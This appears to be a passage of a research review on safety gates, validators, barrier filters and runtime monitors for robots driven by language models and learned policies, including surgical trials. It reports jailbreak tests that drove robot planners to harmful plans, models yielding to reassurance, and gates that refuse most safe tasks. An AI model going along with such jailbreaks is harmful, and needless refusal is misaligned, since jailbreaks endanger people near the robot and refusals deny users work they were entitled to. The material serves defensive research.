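Most systems of this kind validate only finished plans, but *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also validates unfinished ones. It takes a formal description of the actions, the starting facts, the goal and any explicit safety rules. When a reasoning model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses the model, has it write out its plan so far and passes that plan to VAL, a standard validator.

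SafeInferCom responds to VAL's output in one of three ways. If the plan is valid, SafeInferCom accepts it and ends the reasoning. If the plan is safe but does not yet reach the goal, the model continues reasoning. If the plan is unsafe, the model receives the failed step and the reason, and after three identical failures in a row it has to rethink the whole plan. In the main tests, "unsafe" mostly meant that an action's preconditions did not hold, so the results measure whether plans can be carried out more than whether they could cause injuries.

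The researchers ran three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method produced a valid plan.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

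These percentages show how often the model found an acceptable plan, not how often the validator accepted a bad one. If a robot carries out only plans that VAL accepts, a weaker model will have more plans rejected, but even the smallest model cannot make the robot follow a plan that breaks the written specification.

The tests also give evidence about whether a model's written reasoning explains what it does. In 84.4% of its failures on one set of problems, the largest model had written a valid plan and then abandoned it. Across all the problems, the models revised only about a third of their unsafe intermediate plans without help.

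Fast Downward, a conventional planning program with no language model, solved all 500 problems, so why use a language model to plan when a complete formal description exists? Xu and colleagues reply that language models can interpret tasks more flexibly, and that some settings have a validator but no ready-made planner. One is VirtualHome, the household simulator that Yang and colleagues used for the Safety Chip. There, SafeInferCom with up to three rounds raised the largest model's success rate from 34% to 61%. But for a surgical robot with a short, fixed list of skills, a conventional planner may well be the better choice. The language model would then only turn the surgeon's request into a goal, and someone would still have to check that goal.

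### Keeping a moving tool out of the margin

Plan checks use facts such as "clip on artery" and contain almost no geometry. *T3 Planner* (2025) extends them to movement with signal temporal logic, which applies rules about time to continuously changing quantities. For the rule "stay at least 2 mm from the artery", the check takes the path's smallest distance from the artery and subtracts 2 mm. A smallest distance of 2.6 mm scores +0.6 and passes, while 1.7 mm scores −0.3 and fails. If the score on timing is negative, the plan goes back for new timings. *T3 Planner* also simulates the robot's control code in a set of typical cases, but this is a test, not a proof, because an untypical case may turn out differently.

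A robot does not always follow its planned path exactly, so engineers also want a check on each command during the movement. A control barrier function provides one. It is a formula, h(x), that gives the safety margin for any position x of the robot. In the artery example, h is the distance from the tool to the artery minus the protected 2 mm, and the tool is safe as long as h is not negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that keeps it so, which in its simplest form is

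dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin h changes. The margin may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current size. When h reaches zero, the permitted rate is also zero, so the tool can get no closer. The engineer chooses α, which sets how late the tool may slow down.

The tool in the example is 5 mm from the artery, so h = 5 − 2 = 3 mm. With α = 2 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 2 × 3 = 6 mm/s. The language model's command is to move at 10 mm/s straight towards the artery, and a safety filter reduces this to 6 mm/s. The limit falls as the tool advances. After one second at the highest permitted speed, the margin is about 0.4 mm and the limit is about 0.8 mm/s.

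The filter chooses the permitted command that differs least from the original. If the tool were moving diagonally, at 8 mm/s towards the artery and 6 mm/s sideways, the filter would reduce the speed towards the artery to 6 mm/s and leave the sideways speed as it was. It would not alter a command that moved the tool away from the artery.

If the measured position may be wrong by 1.5 mm, the filter has to use a margin of only 1.5 mm, and the speed limit falls to 3 mm/s. The earlier stopping calculation ruled out any movement at 10 mm/s with the same uncertainty. The two results are consistent because the tool needs only about 0.35 mm to react and brake at 3 mm/s.

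Surgical tools usually need several barriers at once. *Actuation and Control of Passive Tendon-Driven Soft Extensions Through Rigid Manipulator Motion* (2026) combines limits on the tool's distance to obstacles, its tilt, its depth and the point where it passes through an opening. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) keeps the robot inside an egg-shaped region during a stitch so that it cannot pull the needle hard enough to tear tissue.

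### A surgical filter in practice

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a filter of this kind on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot. The filter does not depend on how a command was produced, though the planners in this study were not language models. The robot's exact dynamics are hard to write down, so they trained a neural network to predict its movement. The filter allows for the largest prediction errors they measured and keeps the robot near situations covered by the training examples.

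The researchers placed a no-go zone between the robot and its target. The robot entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. Because there were only ten trials with the filter, the true rate of entry could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula used for planner tests with no failures.

The simulated tests were larger, and their results were less consistent. With the filter on, one planner never entered a no-go zone in any of eight combinations of task and zone. Another entered one in 18% of runs on one task, down from 75% without the filter. The theorem behind the filter rules out any entry, so in those runs either one of its assumptions was false or the software did not match the mathematics. The filter also made some tasks much harder to finish. On a needle-picking task, it cut entries from 100% of runs to 5%, but the robot completed the task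 without entering a no-go zone in only 12% of runs.

Hu and colleagues drew the zones by hand as fixed spheres and cylinders. The barrier applied only to the position of the instrument's tip, so it would not stop the shaft behind the tip from crossing a zone.

Other conditions concern the motors. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter can have no permitted command when the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. For example, if breathing pushes the artery towards the tool faster than the motors can pull the tool back, the filter cannot preserve the margin. They derive conditions that rule this out in advance, but only for systems with linear dynamics, which are simpler than most surgical robots.

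The controller must also follow the filter's commands quickly enough. *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (Kim, Iturrate and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the method that doesn't need a full model of the robot but requires errors in the robot's speed to decay at a rate greater than α. A controller too slow for α = 2 would invalidate the 6 mm/s limit even if the arithmetic were right.

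### Handing control to a simpler program

In runtime assurance, a monitor supervises a component that nobody has proved safe, such as a language model or a neural network. When the robot nears an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. Their proofs then need to cover only the monitor and the fallback.

The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. For the tool moving at 10 mm/s, a suitable fallback is to brake and hold still. The earlier stopping calculation shows that the monitor must switch by the time the tool is 3.5 mm from the artery. The tool can move at full speed until then, whereas the barrier filter with α = 2 slows it from the start. However, the fallback stops the tool suddenly, which may not be suitable when the tool is holding tissue.

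*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a smoother version on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The program, Guardrails, continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. As that path gets closer to a limit, Guardrails mixes more of the fallback into the pilot's commands. In September 2024 it completed all 14 test points over five flights, while a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration.

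The measured acceleration exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had limited the commands correctly, but the engineers had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to them. Singletary and colleagues say a wider margin or a more detailed model could remove the excess. It was harmless to the pilot, but a similar modelling error in a surgical robot could use up a 2 mm margin.

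The level turn was the fallback for both the altitude and airspace limits. Guardrails enforced the acceleration limit separately, by capping the command. A surgical robot may need a different fallback at each stage of an operation, because its safe state changes with the task.

### Where the guarantee stops

Each of these proofs depends on the written rules, the model of the world and the sensor data. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee for SafeInferCom excludes errors in grounding the task, omissions from the symbolic model, and failures of perception or physical execution. In their demonstration with a robotic arm, a vision-language model extracted the positions of the blocks from a photograph. If it had recorded a block's position incorrectly, VAL would have validated a plan for the wrong arrangement of blocks.

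Soft tissue is difficult because it moves and changes shape. Suppose the artery drifts towards the tool at 1 mm/s and the filter measures the distance correctly but ignores the drift. The tool can then end up 0.5 mm inside the protected margin (the drift divided by α), still 1.5 mm from the artery. At 5 mm/s, that figure rises to 2.5 mm, more than the whole margin, and the tool could touch the artery in a little over a second. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to errors in the model of motion, but engineers still need to know how large those errors can be. Kim and colleagues note that a good model is hard to derive for robots that interact with human tissue. They tested their method only in simulation.

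*Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns a maximum force into a limit on the robot's position, which requires a further assumption about how the robot's surroundings deform. If tissue resists with 0.5 newtons per millimetre, a limit of 1 newton lets the tool press in by 2 mm. Scar tissue that is twice as stiff would push back with 2 newtons at that depth, so the force would be double what the surgeon allowed even though the filter kept the position within its limit.

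Some rules are missing because nobody thought to write them down. The repaired surgical plan, for example, places one clip, although a cut artery has two ends and can leak from the unclipped one. Any surgeon would notice this, but the validator accepts the plan because no rule requires a second clip. The problem is larger in the household and laboratory tests where ordinary requests became dangerous, because someone would have to anticipate every hazardous combination of objects.

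A language model can write the rules, but it may get them wrong. When no expert checked the formulas, the share of Safety Chip runs that followed the intended rules fell from 100% to 84% in one set of tests and to 94% in the other. A mistranslation can look reasonable. The formula G(cut → F confirmed) contains the same two facts as the clip rule, but it only requires that someone eventually confirms the clip after every cut, so the original dangerous plan would satisfy it. In *As You Wish* (2026), a system for farm robots, language models write both the plan and the formulas for checking it. If the plan and the formulas reflect the same misreading of the instruction, the plan will pass. An expert can reduce this risk by reading the formulas and trying them on a few plans that ought to fail.

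### What a limited guarantee is worth

When all its conditions hold, a proof rules out a whole class of error, whatever the cause. A gate that enforces the clip rule stops every plan that cuts too early, whether the model misunderstood the surgeon, lost track of the steps or obeyed someone who wanted to do harm. In the SayDo tests, several models gave way when an operator simply reassured them, but reassurance cannot affect the automaton's output because it is not one of the automaton's inputs. Engineers also do not have to test all 3.2 million five-step plans that twenty skills allow, because the validator checks whichever one the model writes.

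A proof also narrows what engineers have to test. Once the gate enforces the clip rule, the main remaining doubt about that step is whether the camera software can tell a closed clip from an open one. Suppose one clip in 200 fails to close and the software wrongly approves one in 1,000 of those. The robot would then cut behind an open clip about once in 200,000 operations. To show this by testing the whole robot, engineers would need about 600,000 operations without a failure, but they could support the figure for the camera software with about 3,000 varied images of open clips, all classified correctly.

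## Experiments on gates that allow, refuse or ask

A proof can prevent a robot from cutting too early only if someone has already written the rule about cutting. People also give robots commands that leave out something important. For example, "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" breaks no obvious rule, but the bottle could hold water or medicine, so the gate needs to ask a person. Researchers judge these gates by how many dangerous commands they let through, how many harmless ones they hold up, and how long they take to decide.

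### How SafeGate decides

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) built SafeGate, a six-stage gate described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. In the first stage, a language model reads the command, a description of the room, the robot's abilities and any information the system has about the user. The model checks for physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and actions that succeed but leave a hazard, such as a box where someone could trip over it. For each hazard, it records the severity and whether the robot can prevent it. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones.

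The second stage matches each hazard to a template from a library the researchers wrote, drawing on ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. Each template sets out the conditions that would prevent the hazard, with blanks for the objects involved. In the third stage, conventional software checks a fixed list of conditions in order and acts on the first that holds.

| Order | Condition | Decision |
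|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot cannot prevent a severe hazard | Reject |
| 2 | It is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard | Ask the user |
| 3 | A hazard has no matching template | Hold the command until someone adds a template |
| 4 | A critical fact is missing | Ask the user |
| 5 | The model is unsure whether it has correctly identified a hazard of the highest severity | Ask the user |
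| 6 | None of the above | Authorise |

An order to throw a knife at someone meets the first condition, because no precaution makes it safe. For the command "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter", suppose the language model reports a burn hazard that it rates as severe but preventable, and marks the daughter's age as a critical missing fact. The first two conditions do not hold, and neither does the third if the library has a template for hot liquids. The fourth condition does hold, so SafeGate asks how old she is. If she is sixteen, the model repeats its analysis with that fact and finds nothing else missing, so the rule authorises the command. If she is two, the model may conclude that the robot cannot prevent a burn, in which case the rule rejects the command.

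The rule always gives the same decision for the same labels, but the labels come from a language model. If the model had not marked the daughter's age as critical, the rule would have authorised the coffee immediately.

For an authorised command, the fourth stage fills in the templates to produce a safety contract. The contract contains invariants that must hold throughout the task, guards that must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions that stop the robot. In the coffee example, an invariant might be that the cup stays upright, a guard might be that the daughter is seated before the handover, and an abort condition might be someone stepping too close to the moving arm.

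The fifth stage simulates the plan without moving the robot, as a plan validator does, and checks each step against the contract. If repeated repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the command after all. In the sixth stage, a runtime monitor checks the contract before and after each action. If it finds a violation, it halts the robot and blocks all further actions. Halting is not safe for every task, though it may be reasonable for a robot carrying coffee.

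### SafeGate's results

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a benchmark of 230 commands that they wrote and labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two earlier systems and with two language models that they simply instructed to judge each command.

The two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, cannot ask questions. SELP is a planner that turns the user's command into temporal logic. According to a Purdue PL seminar abstract (2025), it generates several formulas for the same command, groups the equivalent ones and keeps the largest group. It then restricts what the language model can write so that the plan conforms to the formula. *SELP* (Wu, 2024) reported a 20.4% improvement in the safety rate on robot manipulation tasks. RoboGuard starts from general safety rules and uses a language model to work out what they forbid in the robot's current surroundings.

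| Gate | Safe commands accepted (%) | Unsafe commands accepted (%) | Ambiguous commands that led to a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o alone comes from how it organises the decision. It accepted 77 of the 83 safe commands, while GPT-4o alone accepted 43 and asked about the other 40. SafeGate's lead over SELP on safe commands was not statistically significant, but SELP accepted 26 of the 100 unsafe ones. This is less surprising because SELP's designers assumed the command would be safe and concentrated on making the plan follow it.

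SafeGate's perfect score on unsafe commands is limited evidence that it is safe. By the 3/n rule, a gate with no failures in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, even if the robot's real commands resemble the test commands. Real commands may differ, because the researchers wrote the test commands themselves. They also wrote the first templates, so a danger they overlooked would probably be missing from both the templates and the test.

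The score also leaves out the ambiguous commands, which called for a question. The percentages correspond to 46 such commands, and SafeGate asked about only 13. Obi and colleagues suggest that it resolved others through reasoning, but they do not report how many of the remaining 33 it authorised. Any that it authorised could have been dangerous without affecting the 0% figure. Without SafeGate, GPT-4o asked about 42 of the 46, so SafeGate's structure made the model much less likely to ask both needless and necessary questions.

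GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might need less help, although Claude Opus 5.5 was still often too cautious in the EmbodiSafety tests.

The researchers also created 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator. Ten involved things that were harmless on their own but dangerous together. In another ten, the command left out a critical fact, and in the last ten, the action was safe but its result was not. SafeGate stopped all 30, while RoboGuard let 28 through. SELP authorised all ten commands that left out a fact, because it takes its constraints from the text of the command.

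A gate that refused every command would also have stopped all 30, since none of the scenarios was safe. SafeGate authorised none of them, so the scenarios did not test its later stages (the contracts, plan checks and runtime monitor), and the figures support only the first three. The researchers tried the later stages on a physical robot but reported only qualitative results.

### Why RoboGuard's scores differ so much

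In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) had reported far better results for RoboGuard. They gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. A language model applies these rules to a map of the robot's surroundings and writes temporal-logic formulas, such as one that forbids going to a particular person. This model does not see the user's request, which makes it hard for a malicious user to influence the formulas. If the planner proposes a plan that breaks a formula, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that complies.

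The researchers tested ten phrasings of each of seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person, in three types of simulated environment. They used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training. The most effective jailbreaks made the unguarded planner produce a harmful plan in 92.3% of cases, and RoboGuard cut this rate to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attacking software could also see RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks. In a smaller test on a physical wheeled robot, it stopped every attack.

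The two studies tested different kinds of danger. In RoboGuard's own test, the robot mostly travelled to places and inspected things. The harmful behaviours involved people, objects and areas that could appear on its map, and a formula can forbid the robot from approaching them. SafeGate's commands include household tasks in which the danger may depend on what is in a bottle, and RoboGuard has no hazard to forbid if the map labels the object only as "bottle".

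The procedures also differed. Obi and colleagues compared each command with rules written in advance, whereas RoboGuard normally checks a finished plan and updates its formulas as the map changes. In one of RoboGuard's physical trials, the robot had orders to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula and blocked the approach. RoboGuard could not make this later correction in a test of commands alone.

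A third study suggests that household tasks are difficult for RoboGuard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six gates on the same simulated household robot, using several kinds of jailbreak. In 82% of these episodes, RoboGuard did not intervene. Even so, the share that ended in harm fell from 47.7% with no gate to 23.9%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again. The 23.9% is still far above the 2.3% in RoboGuard's own test.

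RoboGuard also depends on how well its language model writes the formulas. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped that model from reasoning before it answered, the attack success rate in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The software that checked plans against the formulas was the same, so the extra failures came from worse formulas.

### Checks that run without a language model

A gate can avoid this problem by using only fixed rules. The gate in *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is about 250 lines of ordinary code that check whether each action's preconditions hold. If a plan has the robot pick up a potato before opening the fridge, the gate blocks the action and gives the planner the reason.

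The gate blocked 206 actions on 38 simulated household tasks with four language models. It checks only whether the robot can carry out an action in its current state, although Bui and colleagues describe the blocked actions as unsafe. It would allow the robot to put a knife in a child's toy box if the robot were holding the knife and the box were open.

The gate added 10.7 percentage points to the share of steps the simulator accepted when the planner wrote its whole plan in one attempt. Gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already broke the task into parts or reasoned about it first. On a separate benchmark, the gate made more plans executable for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters but slightly fewer for one with 14 billion. This type of check therefore seems most useful for small models that run on the robot's own computer.

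After blocking an action, SAGE rewrites only the part of the plan that failed. It needed an average of 1.2 language-model calls to recover from deliberately introduced failures, compared with 2.9 to 3.7 for methods that rewrote the rest of the plan. The smaller rewrites make recovery after a refusal more efficient, but they do not help the gate detect danger.

Rules about injury are harder to write than rules about fridges, and laboratories keep many of their injury rules in manuals. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into a structured form that software can turn into runtime monitors. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a monitor that activates whenever the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix. If the robot is handling one of the two chemicals and the destination already contains the other,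 the monitor blocks the action. Such a monitor would have stopped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from pouring bleach into acid in the SayDo tests, if the record of each container's contents had been correct.

In LabGuard's main test, the translated rules came from types of document that the model had not seen in training. Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors based on an untrained model's translations to 23.8% with monitors based on the trained model's. Since the robots had monitors in both cases, the difference shows the value of better translation, not of having monitors.

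In a separate test, LabGuard caught 41 of 70 unsafe scenarios. With perfect translations it would have caught 54, so translation errors account for 13 of the 29 misses. Catching the other 16 would have required types of monitor that LabGuard does not have, such as one that tracks the heat from a chemical reaction. LabGuard also raised false alarms in 7 of 30 safe scenarios, and would still have raised them in 4 with perfect translations.

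All of these tests took place in simulation, where the software has a record of every container's contents, volume and temperature. A robot in a real laboratory may lack some of this information, for example if a flask is unlabelled.

### Checking the task, the action and the irreversible moment

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to check a robot at three points. The task gate checks the instruction and the camera images before planning begins. The action gate checks each action the planner proposes, and the commit gate checks one last time just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something.

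Suppose the instruction is to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop lies between them. The task is acceptable, so the task gate allows it. The action gate refuses a path over the laptop, and the planner proposes a detour. The commit gate then checks the area below the cup before the robot lets go, because the situation can change after an action begins. In one test, a hand enters the basket while the robot is carrying a knife towards it.

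Only the task gate can end a task. The other two make the planner try something else, because the researchers did not consider their models accurate enough to stop the work.

The researchers tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, each repeated three times. In the table, "harm" includes potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Planner | Harm without LEASH (%) | Harm with LEASH (%) | Safe success without LEASH (%) | Safe success with LEASH (%) |
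|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 | 1.4 | 72.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 5.8 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 | 12.7 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the gates, because LEASH also gives the planner a written policy with 13 safety rules, which the planners without LEASH did not receive. The task gate blocked only about half of the tasks that were unsafe from the start. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which now had the policy, refused the rest themselves. Testing the policy without the gates would show how much each contributes, but Zhu and colleagues considered a full set of such comparisons too expensive.

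The reported accuracy of the action gate has a similar limitation. With the two strongest GPT planners, more than 99.9% of the actions it approved were safe, but those planners seldom proposed dangerous ones. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, the gate let through between 25 and 33 unsafe actions, depending on which model it used. The robot never carried out the refused actions, so the researchers could not tell how many refusals were needless.

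There are signs that some were. In tasks that required remembering an earlier warning, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm without LEASH. With it, their safe success rates fell from 67% and 62% to 49%. LEASH also did not help with excessive caution around people. On a physical robot, none of the planners completed either of two tasks that involved moving a knife or cleaver near a mannequin's hand, with or without LEASH. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had completed similar tasks in 30 of 36 runs without LEASH.

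LEASH does not test whether asking a person helps. When a planner asked for clarification or permission, it always received the same reply, which allowed it to proceed but added no information. In practice, a useful answer to a question about the bottle would identify its contents.

### Missed hazards against needless refusals

Wang and colleagues tested every gate with the same planner, so these trade-offs can be compared directly. The table shows four of the gates, using text without camera images. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are classifiers, models trained to sort inputs into safe and unsafe. Here, Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the instruction and EMBGuard checked the plan. RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about every action. "Harmful requests" are those that used jailbreaks, and the delay is the gate's own processing time on a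 safe task.

| Gate | Intervened on harmful requests (%) | Intervened on safe requests (%) | Harmful requests that still ended in harm (%) | Delay per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 19.5 | 3.4 | 35.6 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 60.0 | 2.7 | 20.1 | Under 1 |
| EMBGuard | 62.0 | 31.1 | 19.6 | Under 1 |
| RoboSafe | 92.8 | 91.0 | 5.8 | 22.81 |

RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but it intervened almost as often on safe requests as on harmful ones. It prevented harm mainly by stopping the robot from doing anything, and the robot completed only 11% of the safe tasks. Llama Guard 3 Vision was much better at distinguishing safe requests from harmful ones, but a fifth of the harmful requests still led to harm.

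Adding camera images made the two classifiers worse as gates. When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked plans with an image as well as text, it missed 66% of harmful requests instead of 44%. It also wrongly stopped fewer safe requests, 12% instead of 22%, so the image seems to have made it more lenient overall. The newer models in LEASH may not have the same weakness, but a gate with a camera does not necessarily make better use of the scene.

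Needless refusals matter more in daily use than in these tests, because most real commands are harmless. SafeGate stopped 6 of the 83 safe commands in its benchmark, or 7.2%. More than half of the commands labelled safe or unsafe were unsafe, so 94% of its stops were correct. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, SafeGate would, at the same rate, stop about 72 harmless commands for every dangerous one. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that a robot that turns to people too often can overwhelm them and slow the work.

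False alarms add up when a gate checks every action. If it wrongly stops 2% of safe actions, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks with ten actions. A task gate runs only once per task, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but it cannot react to a hand that appears after that check.

A second gate reduces missed hazards only if it catches some that the first one misses. In the SafeGate scenarios with missing facts, both SELP and RoboGuard authorised all ten commands, so using both would have caught none of them. A preconditions check like SAGE's and a learned gate like those in LEASH have less in common, and a robot could use both. But if both rely on the same camera software, a mistake about what is in the gripper could lead to the wrong decision at both gates.

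### How much time a gate has

Fixed rules are much faster. SAGE's gate takes about 0.008 milliseconds to check a plan. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds per task in the tests by Wang and colleagues, mostly because a language model has to write the formulas for each scene.

Zhu and colleagues first tried GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, as the gate in LEASH. Each call took about 20 seconds in initial tests and about 12 seconds in a later measurement, and a task needed ten or more calls. They switched to decision models, which return a score instead of text and take 1.5 to 2 seconds. As a task gate, the faster model they chose as the default judged 81% of tasks correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-6 Luna.

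With the decision model, average task time for the two strongest GPT planners rose by 1.66%, from 245 to 249 seconds. This understates the delay on a task that runs to the end, since ten calls to the decision model would take at least 15 seconds. Refused tasks probably ended early and lowered the average. The percentage is also small because the planners are slow.

A delay of 1.5 seconds is acceptable before a movement starts but far too long during one. The surgical tool in the earlier example would reach the artery after half a second, before a decision model returned its score. A learned gate this slow can therefore check the surgeon's request or the next planned action while the tool is stationary, but a much faster check has to protect the artery once the tool is moving.

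## Trials on physical robots in surgery, laboratories and factories

Physical trials show whether a planner and its checks can cope with problems that a simulation can leave out, such as uncertain object positions, slipping instruments, stretched cables, shiny objects that cameras miss, and tissue that gives way under the instrument. Most researchers report only how often the robot finished its task. That rate doesn't measure safety, because a robot can finish a task and still injure someone, or fail harmlessly because a check stopped it.

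In several surgical trials, a smaller network trained on recorded operations chooses the robot's movements, instead of a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4. Engineers call this kind of network a policy because it determines how the robot acts on its sensor data. A language model doing the same job would need many of the same checks.

### Early surgical planners

*SUFIA* (Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to let a general-purpose language model direct a surgical robot. It connected GPT-4 Turbo to a da Vinci Research Kit. The surgeon asks in ordinary words for an action, such as passing a needle from one arm to the other, and the model writes a plan and a short program. The program can call only a fixed set of functions. Some find objects with the camera, some move the arms, and one returns control to the surgeon.

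The model is instructed to return control if the camera software can't find an object or if the model can't determine how to do the task. It is also encouraged to check that the needle is where it should be, and to make a new plan if it isn't.

The robot lifted a needle in all ten physical trials but passed it between the arms in only five of ten. Moghani and colleagues attributed two failures to planning and three to execution. The robot's cables let the grippers drift from their commanded positions, which could make the robot drop the needle.

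Both conditions for returning control to the surgeon require the system to detect that it is having difficulty. In a simulated test, the robot had to grip the rim of a blood vessel and pull it open. Three of the ten attempts failed because the model did not turn the gripper correctly. If the model has found the vessel and written a plausible plan, neither condition is met, so the system does not call the surgeon even if the plan is wrong.

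*From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy* (Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a blood-suction planner with no step for returning control to a person. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, ranks the pools of blood in a picture, and a separate policy moves the suction tool to each in turn. A person can add guidelines to the prompt. Without them, the model tended to prioritize a pool containing a clot, but it left clots until last when the prompt included a guideline to do so.

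Zargarzadeh and colleagues tested the planner in 400 simulated scenes, without a physical robot. When one pool was actively bleeding, following the planner's ranking cleared that pool in about 2.6 simulated seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for a random order. They left rule-based checks, collision detection and force-based limits on the tool to future work.

### SRT-H and its self-corrections

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed the system in *SRT-H* to recover from small mistakes without a surgeon's help. It divides the work between two policies on a da Vinci robot. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the system, the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds and produces the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder", and a possible correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. It also sets a flag that determines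 which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives. The low-level policy combines that instruction with camera images to produce about two seconds of movement.

To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the researchers deliberately put it in bad positions, such as beside a gallbladder it had failed to grasp, and recorded a person correcting the problem. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the trained system correcting its own mistakes. In one, the clip applier heads for both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to a single tube. In others, the robot overshoots a tube or misses the gallbladder and tries again.

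SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It paused for people to load clips and change tools, but nobody corrected its movements. The 17 steps cover only clipping and cutting the tubes, one part of removing a gallbladder, though ZME Science quotes Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins as calling this "really a full procedure".

With eight successes in eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same exact formula used for planner tests with no failures. The high-level policy predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time, the need for a correction 95%, and the right correction 70%. At one instruction every three seconds, a five-minute operation needs 100 instructions, so 97% accuracy would mean about three wrong steps. The robot evidently recovered from whatever errors it made in these trials, but it could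 not have recovered from cutting the wrong tube.

The project page describes no separate check on an instruction before the robot moves. The high-level policy supervises the low-level one, but it also chooses the instructions. Both policies depend on the endoscope, so both lose that view if blood covers the lens.

Engineers could add a check at this point, because the instructions are in words and come from a limited set. A fixed rule could block "cut" until the robot has placed every clip. That rule would not have caught the clip applier heading for both tubes, since the instruction may have been correct and the movement wrong. Catching that error would require a check on the trajectory or a second view of the tissue.

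A person can also correct SRT-H by voice, because its low-level policy accepts instructions in ordinary language. The person is then a supervisor who has to notice the problem in time, not a human in the loop.

### From removed organs to living animals

A removed gallbladder does not bleed or move with breathing, and there is no patient whom a bad cut could harm. In one demonstration, the SRT-H team used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. This tested whether the policy can recognise stained tissue, but the dye does not keep flowing and cover the artery again, as blood from a damaged vessel would.

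In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits. The policy then operated on four other live rabbits with two robot arms and completed the operation in three. It is not a language model, but the trial shows particularly clearly which decisions a person made and which checks ran automatically.

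A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation was in (approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut). The researchers had intended a separate network to identify the phase from the endoscope images, but in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. The surgeon was in effect doing the planner's job, which is to choose the next phase.

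SRT-H's high-level policy chose the next step with 97% accuracy on removed organs, but the rabbit trial suggests that such accuracy may not carry over to a living body. The phase network in that trial is a different model, so its failure does not predict how badly SRT-H would do.

The policy could switch on the electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with an electric current, only if five conditions held:

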